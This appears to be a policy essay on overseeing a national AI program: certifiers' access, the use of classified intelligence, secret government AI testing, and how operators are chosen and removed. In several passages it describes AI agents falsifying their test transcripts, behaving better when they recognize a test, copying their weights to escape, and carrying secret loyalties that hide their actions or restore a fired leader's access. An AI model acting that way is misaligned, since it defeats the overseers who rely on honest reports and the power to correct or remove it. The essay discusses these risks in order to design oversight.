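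The right to refuse certification is worth little without access to the raw evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld its cooling tests from Congress, engineers for the space shuttle Columbia couldn't get pictures of its wing, and investigators at Los Alamos had a false inventory sheet. In an AI program, certifiers should be able to read full test transcripts, rerun the tests, and check the computer logs separately, since agents have already falsified parts of their own transcripts.

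Someone still has to take responsibility for the whole program. At the weapons laboratories, the department, the NNSA and the contractors could blame one another. By contrast, when Griffin overruled his chief engineer and chief safety officer, it was clear who had made the decision. The head of an AI program could have the same power to overrule staff on reversible decisions, provided that every override was put in writing and sent to someone outside the program. For irreversible decisions, the head should also need approval from someone who isn't responsible for winning the race.

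### Where AI is different

The Navy has established tests for many of the faults it worries about, such as ultrasound for welds. An AI model, unlike a weld, may behave better when it recognizes a test, so a certifier could confirm that the control team had run every required test and still not know whether the model was safe. A certifier who could refuse approval, as the Navy's can, would stop careless work but wouldn't settle the hardest disagreements about a model.

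AI also changes faster than submarines, which can serve for decades and teach engineers much that applies to the next one. An AI program's tests might become outdated within months, and each revision would give the officials responsible for speed a chance to argue for weaker tests. It would help to let the certifiers propose the revisions and require the head of the program to explain any rejection.

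A fleet can learn from thousands of similar patrols, but an AI program might complete only ten large training runs. If all ten passed without an accident, its leaders could be 95 percent confident only that the risk was below about 26 percent per run. Even that assumes the runs were equally dangerous, but each would probably produce a more capable model than the last. Ten runs without an accident might therefore make the leaders much more confident than they should be.

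Accidents or security scandals prompted most of the reforms in these cases. NASA could investigate after Challenger and Columbia, and the Navy could fix its other submarines after the Thresher sank. An AI program that lost control of a superintelligence might not get the chance to make reforms afterward. The program would therefore have to give its certifiers money, access and the right to refuse approval before anything had gone badly wrong, when impatient officials could most easily argue that nobody needed them.

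## Does classified information improve the body's judgment?

A certifier who checks only whether the tests are complete doesn't need classified information, but the head of the program would rely on it, as Harris and Harris recommend. Classified intelligence could greatly improve some decisions, though secrecy also hides mistakes and can keep a warning from the people who most need it.

### What intelligence could reveal

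Secret intelligence could tell the body several things that its own tests can't:

- How close a rival is. Satellite images can show a new data center and its power lines, and intercepted messages might reveal how well a training run went.
- Whether a rival has stolen the weights. A careful thief may leave nothing in the program's logs, but a source inside the rival's lab might recognize the model.
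- Which staff a foreign service is targeting. The program could warn a researcher, or help one whose relatives abroad are under pressure, before anything leaks.
- Whether a rival has lost control of a system. The program's own models might have the same fault, and the two governments would have an urgent reason to talk.

Some of this can be learned without spies, who are most useful for finding out what a lab hasn't released. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can test them. In July, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7.

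Better information helps only if it could change the decision. In the earlier example, a four-month pause lowered the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points. Suppose the leaders consider a rival's victory half as bad as losing control, and think each month of delay is equally likely to add 0.5 or 3 points to the chance of that victory.

If the true figure is 0.5, the pause adds 2 points of rival risk, which count as 1, and the program gains 2 points overall. If the true figure is 3, the pause adds 12 points, which count as 6, and the program loses 3. Leaders who can't tell which figure is right would do better not to pause, because pausing would lose them half a point on average. A perfect source would let them pause only when it helped, for an average gain of 1 point. A source who was right 75 percent of the time would be worth about 0.4 points. One who was right 60 percent of the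 time would be worth nothing, because the leaders would do just as well by never pausing.

Good intelligence can greatly change estimates of a rival's strength. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after analysts had studied new satellite photographs, the estimate was 10 to 25. The "missile gap" that had frightened American voters in 1960 was in America's favor. If the leaders of an AI program learned that China was much further behind than they had thought, they could pause for a long time without losing their lead. But if they learned that China was close behind, they might become less careful, as the race model predicts.

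### Sharing a secret without exposing its source

Members of the balancing body would have different clearances, and agencies restrict some reports to a short list of named readers.

Suppose a Chinese engineer tells an American officer that her lab received the program's stolen weights on March 12. Only two members of the body may read the full report, which describes her job and the meeting. Below a dividing line called a tear line, analysts write a version for everyone else: "A leading Chinese lab has probably had a copy of our model since the spring." That version lets the head of control plan for a rival that has the weights.

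The analysts write "the spring" instead of the exact date because perhaps five people at the lab knew that date, and Chinese investigators could question all five. The program might also expose the engineer without releasing any of the report, for example by shutting down a particular server the morning after the meeting.

Removing the source from an intelligence claim makes it safer to share but harder to judge. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports based on what he said, although American officials hadn't been able to question him properly. A reader who saw only the reports could easily have thought the evidence was strong.

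An AI program could reduce this danger by requiring each summary to state how many independent sources support it and how confident the analysts are. At least one member responsible for control should also see the full report. Otherwise the head of strategy could say that secret evidence ruled out a pause, and nobody who favored a pause could check that claim.

### How agencies decide whether to reveal a software flaw

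The US government already weighs secrecy against safety through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Agencies use it to decide what to do when one of them discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. They can keep the flaw secret and use it to hack foreign computers, or tell the maker, who can then protect everyone who uses the software, including foreign targets. "Equities" are the interests that each agency has in the outcome.

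The United States Government (2017) published the charter for the process in November 2017. It works like this:

1. The agency that found the flaw reports it to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object.
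3. If an agency objects, experts from both sides meet within seven business days to look for a solution.
4. If they can't find one, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote.
5. An agency that disagrees with the vote can appeal through the National Security Council's process.
6. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders each year.

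The board normally meets once a month and has members from ten departments and agencies: Defense (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the intelligence director's office, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office.

Members consider four kinds of interest. The first is defensive, and includes how many people use the product and how likely an enemy is to find the flaw. The second is the flaw's value for spying, military operations and police work, which counts against disclosing it. The third and fourth are possible damage to the government's relations with companies and with other countries. The charter doesn't give these interests numerical weights, but its default is that agencies should disclose a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it.

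A balancing body could adopt that default for discoveries about control. If its researchers learned why a common training method makes models deceptive, they would share the finding unless someone showed that secrecy mattered more. The appeal route would also help, because it specifies what happens when agencies can't agree, which Harris and Harris leave open. But the timetable would be too slow for an emergency. Steps two and three can take 13 business days, and the next board meeting may be weeks away unless someone calls a special one.

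The government published the charter under pressure. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) traced much of the demand for openness to the Shadow Brokers, a group that had leaked some of the NSA's hacking tools. The Washington Times (2017) reported concern about the government's hoarding of flaws and the attacks that followed when it lost control of its tools. In one such attack, WannaCry, criminals used a leaked NSA tool to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The NSA had reportedly used the underlying flaw for about five years before warning Microsoft.

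Critics also complained that the government exploited flaws instead of alerting the companies that could fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The Open Technology Institute, a reform group that had called the process highly secretive, welcomed the charter in New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

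The charter left some reasons for suspicion. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it has more to gain than most agencies from keeping flaws secret. An agency can also buy a flaw from a contractor under an agreement that forbids disclosure, which may keep the flaw out of the normal process. And because the charter is a policy, a president can change it without Congress.

The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary, but makes giving the report to Congress optional. Congress later required annual reports. In the first public figures, the intelligence director's office said that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had first gone through the process in earlier years. It didn't say how many they had kept secret, so outsiders still can't tell whether agencies follow the default.

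### The secret tests for American AI models

The government now has a partly secret process for AI as well. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026.

The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

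The order describes a voluntary framework for this review, though some summaries call the review mandatory. Under its terms, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* also describes the framework as voluntary. The government can still pressure a company by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

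The benchmark measures a model's hacking ability, so it would help a balancing body less than its name suggests. A model that scores low could still deceive its operators. The order also creates a new risk of leaks. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal AI testing unit, to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's report.

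On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported halt. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign theft was a real danger. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and pointed out that the center had publicly exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked officials to let it publish "to the extent possible".

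Officials have since extended the secrecy from the tests to the rules. They finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to release it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics said the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders wouldn't know the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies were taking part.

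Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and got 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

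The testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research". Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

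The halt is only partial. NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, six days before the one of Kimi K3. An entry in NIST's list of updates covers another Chinese model that came out in mid-August. On November 24, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the agency asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. All the model assessments cover Chinese systems, so the halt may apply mainly to American ones. If so, the government is telling the public more about a rival's models than about the ones most Americans use.

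There is a good argument for keeping the hacking tests secret. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to pass or fail on purpose, and a rival could learn which abilities worry the NSA. These risks don't justify hiding who takes part, who can see the results or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The VEP keeps individual flaws secret under a public charter, and the AI framework could work the same way.

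### Britain's arrangement

Britain's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, has close links to the country's intelligence agencies but belongs to a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was on the advisory board of the institute's forerunner, a 2023 task force. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, it promised closer work with defense scientists and the rest of the national security community.

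The institute can therefore ask intelligence specialists about a threat without leaving them to decide which models matter, whereas the American order gives them that decision. It publishes much of its research on both American and Chinese models, though it withholds details that would help an attacker. It also has far more money than the American center, whose budget ABC News put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

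A balancing body would probably do better with the British division of work, in which intelligence officers supply facts about rivals and technical staff with their own budget judge the models. But the British institute relies largely on companies giving it access voluntarily, and it can't stop a training run. It might also lose its openness if it had to decide how fast a secret national program should go.

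### Two warnings from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, but most of the staff didn't know what the uranium was for. In a talk three decades later, the physicist Richard Feynman described how this almost caused a disaster. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution. He asked if they would handle the solution the same way once the uranium was enriched. They said they would, and were alarmed when he asked whether it might explode.

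The army officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But they didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them much better at splitting uranium. A far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. The reaction could release enough radiation to kill the people nearby, though it wouldn't destroy a city.

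Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, told him to say that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the process worked. The officers agreed after a few minutes' discussion, and the plant's engineers began redesigning their equipment. The hazard was real, though Feynman was a famous storyteller and may have embellished the details.

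Compartmentalization had separated the people who understood the danger from the people who could cause it. An AI program could easily do the same. Suppose the control team learns that a model has tried to copy its weights, and classifies the discovery. A network engineer who doesn't know might then install a faster connection to the same machines. The engineer needs to know that the model may try to escape through the network, but doesn't need the full report. Someone in the program should be responsible for finding everyone whose work a new danger affects, whatever their clearance.

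Secrecy had also slowed the work. At Los Alamos, Feynman supervised young technicians who ran calculations without knowing their purpose. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what they were working on, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Part of the gain came from better methods they had found, but Feynman thought they looked for those methods because they knew the purpose of the work.

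The other warning concerns intelligence about a rival. Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. British intelligence had largely stopped believing in one by early 1944. That November, an American mission called Alsos captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one.

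The Manhattan Project didn't slow down after the Alsos mission found that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds before the bombs fell on Japan. Most of his colleagues received no official word of the Alsos findings, so they couldn't argue that the reason for hurrying had gone.

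Even sharing the intelligence widely might not have changed the pace. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb there. The government had also spent close to $2 billion, which officials would have found hard to explain without a weapon. Leaders had these reasons to continue after the rival disappeared, so they weren't simply ignoring intelligence.

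An AI program could make the same change of purpose easier to notice by having the balancing body write down, before it asks how close China is, how it would respond to each possible answer. For example, it might commit to a six-month pause if analysts put China more than a year behind. Leaders could still break the commitment, but they would have to state their new reason for hurrying.

### How outsiders can check a secret decision

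Almost all members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing that it was meant to build an atomic bomb. In February 1944, the secretary of war and two other officials told three House leaders about the bomb to secure continued funding. They told a few senators in June.

Congress now has permanent intelligence committees whose members can read classified reports. For the most sensitive covert operations, though, a president can limit notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The Pentagon can similarly limit what it tells Congress about some of its most secret programs.

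Such a small group may not understand what it hears. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret NSA surveillance program but couldn't discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't fully evaluate the program, but it continued. A member of Congress would have the same difficulty with a safety case, which can be hard to judge even with expert help.

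The congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission had expert staff and a legal right to full and current information, but the commission still tried to hide its cooling tests. So Congress would need staff who could visit an AI program and examine its records, as well as a law requiring the program to report. The staff should see the raw test results and the intelligence that leaders used to justify moving faster.

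Scientists from outside the government can help if they get clearances. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government on secret work since 1960. In 2006, it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and concluded that the plutonium in most warhead types would last at least 100 years, about twice as long as some earlier estimates. The energy department released a public summary, and members of Congress used it to question whether the country needed a new warhead so soon.

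Outsiders can also make an estimate worse. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outside critics, Team B, reexamine its secret evidence about Soviet forces. The panel was full of people who already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. An AI program would need reviewers who disagree with one another, and its leaders shouldn't be the only ones choosing them.

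The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A secret program can't publish most of its evidence, but it will eventually be possible to check some of its judgments. If analysts predict in January that a Chinese lab will match a certain American model within four months, the lab's public releases may later show whether they were right. The body could seal such predictions when analysts make them and let congressional staff score them a year later. Within a few years, Congress would know whether the program's intelligence usually made Chinese labs look closer to American ones than they were.

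## Who counts as a competent operator, and who can remove one?

Scoring predictions would help Congress judge the program's analysts, but someone still has to act on what the analysts report. Harris and Harris conclude that the only way to balance security, control and progress is to put competent operators in charge. Earlier in their report, though, they warn that "just putting the right people in charge won't be enough", because power corrupts and because an advanced AI might learn to persuade or compel its operators. They don't define competence. They ask how a program could remove someone who seems compromised and keep the removal process honest, but they leave both questions to the program's designers.

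### Four abilities, rarely in one person

An operator needs enough technical judgment to tell a real warning from a faulty test. They also need experience running something large, since the job involves thousands of staff, new buildings and suppliers who miss deadlines. Alertness to security risks would help them notice that a reasonable request for a faster network connection also gives a spy a way to get data out. And they have to want bad news, because staff soon stop bringing it to a leader who punishes them for it.

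That last ability is the hardest to test, since every candidate will claim to have it. The people choosing could ask a candidate's former subordinates when the candidate last changed a plan because of them. They could also run an exercise in which the candidate receives an ambiguous deception test and, a day later, a report that a rival has caught up. A good candidate would want to see the test transcripts and find out where the report came from, while a worse one would ask for a summary of both and defend the schedule.

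A general would probably know how to run a large organization, keep secrets and take orders from civilians. But few generals could judge a model's test results, and officers usually change posts every two or three years. Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, had overseen the construction of the Pentagon and was not a physicist. He managed because he chose a very good scientist to work under him.

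The head of an AI lab would understand the technology and know whom to hire, but would probably be weak on security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed that the company's leaders knew about the spying but expected no serious punishment for poor security, whereas falling behind would cost them their power. If he was right, the same people might behave differently in a job they could lose over a theft. Another researcher called one unnamed lab chief a power-hungry "pathological liar", and most of the others the brothers asked broadly agreed. A program would want to check claims like these before hiring anyone, though anonymous colleagues can hold grudges.

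An experienced intelligence chief would know how rivals steal things and how often secret reports are wrong, but might not recognize a model that was deceiving its testers. Holding the office doesn't guarantee that experience. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator.

A safety researcher would be the best of the four at recognizing a dangerous test result. But many safety researchers have never managed more than a small team or worked with classified information. They can also be bad at accepting that their own method of control has failed.

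The program would therefore need a small group of leaders whose abilities complement one another. A good manager can learn security rules in a few months and rely on a deputy for technical judgment. But a leader who doesn't want to hear about problems will ignore the deputy too, so willingness to hear bad news should probably matter most in choosing the head.

### Oppenheimer's clearance and the actual spies

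Groves chose Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos even though Oppenheimer had never run anything large. Army security officers objected because Oppenheimer's wife, brother and former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes the party supported. In June 1943, agents followed him to the former fiancée's apartment in San Francisco, where he stayed the night. Boris Pash, the Army's counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, recommended removing him.

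By July 1943, Oppenheimer had been running the laboratory for months without a full clearance. On July 20, Groves ordered the security office to clear him without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have", and called him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves was responsible for both secrecy and the schedule, and he accepted a higher risk of a leak because he thought replacing Oppenheimer would take too long. To limit that risk, agents opened Oppenheimer's mail, listened to his phone calls and worked as his drivers.

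Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave secrets to the Soviet Union, but historians have found no good evidence that Oppenheimer did. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and joined the British team on the Manhattan Project. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe instead of investigating him themselves. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and confessed in 1950. Hall was an American who arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

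The security officers were right to worry about political conviction, which led both men to spy, but they misjudged who would act on it. Vetting often singles out the wrong people because spies are rare. Suppose a program has 1,000 staff, including five spies, and its checks flag 60 percent of the spies and 10 percent of everyone else. The checks would flag three spies and about 100 honest people, and miss two spies. A flagged person would have about a 3 percent chance of being a spy, compared with 0.2 percent for someone who passed.

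The program could do its work without most of those 100 honest people, but it might need one or two of them. So it makes sense to allow a few exceptions, with close monitoring, and to require the head of the program to sign each one, as Groves did. But Oppenheimer's innocence doesn't show that Groves judged the risk well, because a gamble with a 3 percent chance of disaster usually turns out fine. A director who was a spy could have handed over nearly everything.

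### Rickover's interviews and the eight-year term

Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program from 1949 to 1982 and personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join it. Some of his methods were absurd. He had the front legs of the candidate's chair shortened so that people kept sliding forward, and he sent some candidates to sit in a closet. But he was often testing whether they would admit something awkward. When he asked Jimmy Carter, then a young naval officer, whether he had always done his best at the Naval Academy, Carter said no. Rickover asked him why not, and accepted him into the program.

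Nobody can say how well the interviews worked, because nobody knows how the rejected officers would have done. Psychologists generally find that unstructured interviews predict job performance poorly. The Navy also put the successful candidates through about a year of hard training and kept examining them afterward, which probably contributed more to the program's excellent safety record than the interviews did. Rickover's habits for getting bad news may be easier to copy. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories wrote to him directly, and he read carbon copies of the letters his headquarters staff typed each day. The head of an AI program could read a random sample of raw test transcripts every morning.

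Rickover was also hard to remove. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, which would have forced him to retire in 1953, but his supporters in Congress intervened. Repeated extensions kept him in service for almost three more decades, long past the usual retirement age. He held positions in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and reportedly could send a request from one and approve it at the other. The Navy secretary finally forced him out in 1982, and in 1985 censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for his program.

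In February 1982, as Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order giving later directors an eight-year term. Congress later made the term law. The energy and Navy secretaries can end it early or extend it, so it is weaker than it sounds. Its main value is that directors expect to still be in the job when their decisions cause trouble. An officer on a two-year posting, by contrast, gains from meeting this year's deadline and can leave a neglected fault to a successor. The term also makes it normal for a successful director to leave, which it never was under Rickover.

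It is less effective at keeping a director who has better prospects elsewhere. Admiral John Richardson took over Naval Reactors in 2012 and left in 2015 to lead the whole Navy.

An eight-year term would suit an AI program poorly, because the director's technical knowledge could be out of date in two years. If the program built superintelligence in the director's second year, the same person would control it for six more. A shorter term would help. The program could also require a new appointment before its models passed certain levels of ability, so that someone chosen to run a research program would not automatically control a system that could be used as a superweapon.

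### Hiring them now

Most senior federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. The government will never match such offers, but it may not have to. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers see their work as a calling and would accept an inconvenient, closely watched job to avoid being left behind. That is plausible for people building the most advanced system in the world, but less plausible for the people checking their work. In a public-private partnership, the companies could keep paying the builders their usual salaries, while the government would have to recruit overseers on its own pay scale.

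Clearances are also slow. In early 2025, a new top-secret clearance took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. If a program had the eight-month lead estimated by the Institute for Progress, it could lose all of it before a new head of control was allowed to read the test results. The program could grant temporary access sooner, but it would then be trusting people before finishing the checks.

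The program's need for foreign-born researchers makes this harder. Former intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that China puts pressure on ethnic Chinese researchers abroad, including some American citizens, through relatives at home. The pressure reportedly starts with a relative's medical care or career and can go as far as prison. The brothers suggest an executive order that would tie access to the program to private background checks and let labs dismiss people based on the results. This would speed up vetting, but researchers could lose their careers because they have family in China, with little chance to respond.

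Rules based on birthplace are also a crude defense against spying. The German-born Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi came from Italy. A ban on foreign-born scientists would have excluded both of them along with the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it would have admitted Theodore Hall, a spy born in New York.

Officials who own shares in a lab they used to work for may have a financial reason to oppose a pause. If an official owned $20 million of stock and a long pause would cut its value by a fifth, voting for the pause would cost the official $4 million, or roughly 20 years' government pay. Federal law generally forbids officials to take part in decisions that would directly affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. They can sell the shares and defer the tax, though shares in a private company may be hard to sell. The usual alternative is to stay out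 of the decision, but in a program that had merged the leading labs, almost every important decision would affect the official's old employer.

The federal AI testing center shows how hard these jobs are to fill and keep filled. Collin Burns became its director in April 2026, and the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Burns had led research at OpenAI on how weaker overseers might supervise stronger models, so he had something close to the technical skill a balancing body needs. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, as MeriTalk noted. Fall left in July after about three months, and an official said the appointment had always been temporary.

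Arvind Raman then became acting director, about three weeks after taking charge of the center's parent agency. NIST (2026) said he had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. He had the background for either job but had to do both. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't by November, although OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

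The administration never gave a detailed public explanation for the departures, so outsiders can't tell whether Burns lost the job because of a real conflict of interest or because of politics. Either reason would make it harder for a program to recruit, because the people who understand the most capable models have mostly worked for the companies that build them, and few would leave those companies for a job they might lose after four days.

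Turnover has affected more than one office. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, left in March without a named replacement. The first chief AI officer of the federal cybersecurity agency resigned in February 2025, and GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists the current holder as "unknown".

The Pentagon has long had a staffing problem of its own. GAO (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which jobs needed AI skills. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, October 2026) reported a new GAO finding that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. A council that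 was supposed to work on these issues didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities.

Meanwhile, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department's January 2026 strategy seeks to prioritize speed, and that by February the department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for every filled post in the responsible-AI office. Other offices presumably do much of the testing. But ten jobs is a tiny number for an organization of the Pentagon's size, so a shortage of money or experts can't fully explain the vacancies. Filling them doesn't seem to have been urgent. A balancing body could also be left understaffed if the people in charge of speed controlled its hiring.

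The government has tried to recruit people from the technology industry by letting them serve part-time or for short terms. In June 2025, the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the startup Thinking Machines Lab, and could serve part-time without leaving their companies. In December 2025, the government's personnel office announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for about two years each. Partner companies could also lend managers.

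These schemes are good for getting advice and engineers quickly, but not for finding someone to stop a training run. An executive who serves a few weeks a year can't follow the daily test results, and one on leave from a lab may be making major decisions about a past and future employer. A full-time official who sold their shares and agreed not to return to a lab for several years would be more independent, but the government would have to pay much more to attract one.

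### When nobody can refuse the operator

An able operator can become dangerous because people trust them and make exceptions for them. Rickover's admirers kept extending his appointment, but he still needed his staff's cooperation, which the head of an AI program might not need.

Harris and Harris warn that someone appointed for four years to oversee a superintelligence project might end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody intended that when making the appointment. Even before superintelligence, they write, one person at a computer might be able to launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else's approval or knowledge. As automated researchers replace human ones, fewer people will see a lab's most advanced work, and one researcher joked that OpenAI's innermost circle might eventually consist of its president, Greg Brockman.

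*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader instead of to the law. They might have secret loyalties that someone has trained into them and ordinary tests miss. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, planning and persuasion, so that nobody else could resist them. A government program would make the third especially likely, because good security means giving very few people access.

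Secret loyalties in AI models would also undermine efforts to remove an operator. Suppose the head of the program has a trusted engineer train a model to favor the head's interests. The president later fires the head and revokes their password. If that model is already helping to train its successor and monitor the network, it could pass on the loyalty, hide what it had done or restore the head's access. The new leadership would have to check every important model before relying on any of them.

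Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and give several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. But each additional group with access gives spies another target, and a model that can refuse illegal orders might wrongly refuse a lawful one in an emergency. Still, the leak risk from a few carefully guarded copies for congressional or judicial use would be fairly small compared with the risk of leaving one person in sole command.

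The program should also test whether it can remove its head before it needs to. An office outside the head's control could have the power to revoke the head's access to models, weights and buildings. Twice a year, that office could suspend the head without warning for a few hours and check that all of this access ended. If a drill failed, only the head could fix the problem, which is a good reason to start the drills early.

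### What each way of removing an operator costs

A fixed term causes almost no delay while the work is going well, but it can slow the program a lot when it ends, because the program loses an experienced leader and the Senate may take months to confirm another. It also protects only against someone staying too long. After J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, Congress limited its directors to ten, but presidents can still fire them sooner, as President Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

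Dual appointment can save time, as it did when Rickover approved his own requests, but it causes delays when the two people responsible for appointing or removing the head disagree. Suppose two cabinet secretaries share the power to remove the head and judge independently. Each has an 80 percent chance of deciding to remove a dangerous operator and a 10 percent chance of deciding to remove a good one. If both must agree, they will remove 64 percent of dangerous operators and 1 percent of good ones. If either can act alone, they will remove 96 percent of dangerous operators but also 19 percent of good ones.

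A compromise would let either secretary suspend the head for two weeks but require both to agree to a dismissal. The program would catch most dangerous operators quickly, and a head suspended by mistake would usually return after two weeks. The real benefit would be smaller than the one calculated from these invented numbers, because both secretaries work for the same president and may make the same mistake.

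A rule that allows removal only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect, protects an operator who gives unwelcome advice. It also slows removal, because someone has to investigate and hear the operator's side while the operator either stays in charge or is suspended. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, Congress probably couldn't use such a rule to stop a president from firing the program's head. Congress could still try to require a written explanation, which might take an afternoon to write and would make a purely political firing more embarrassing.

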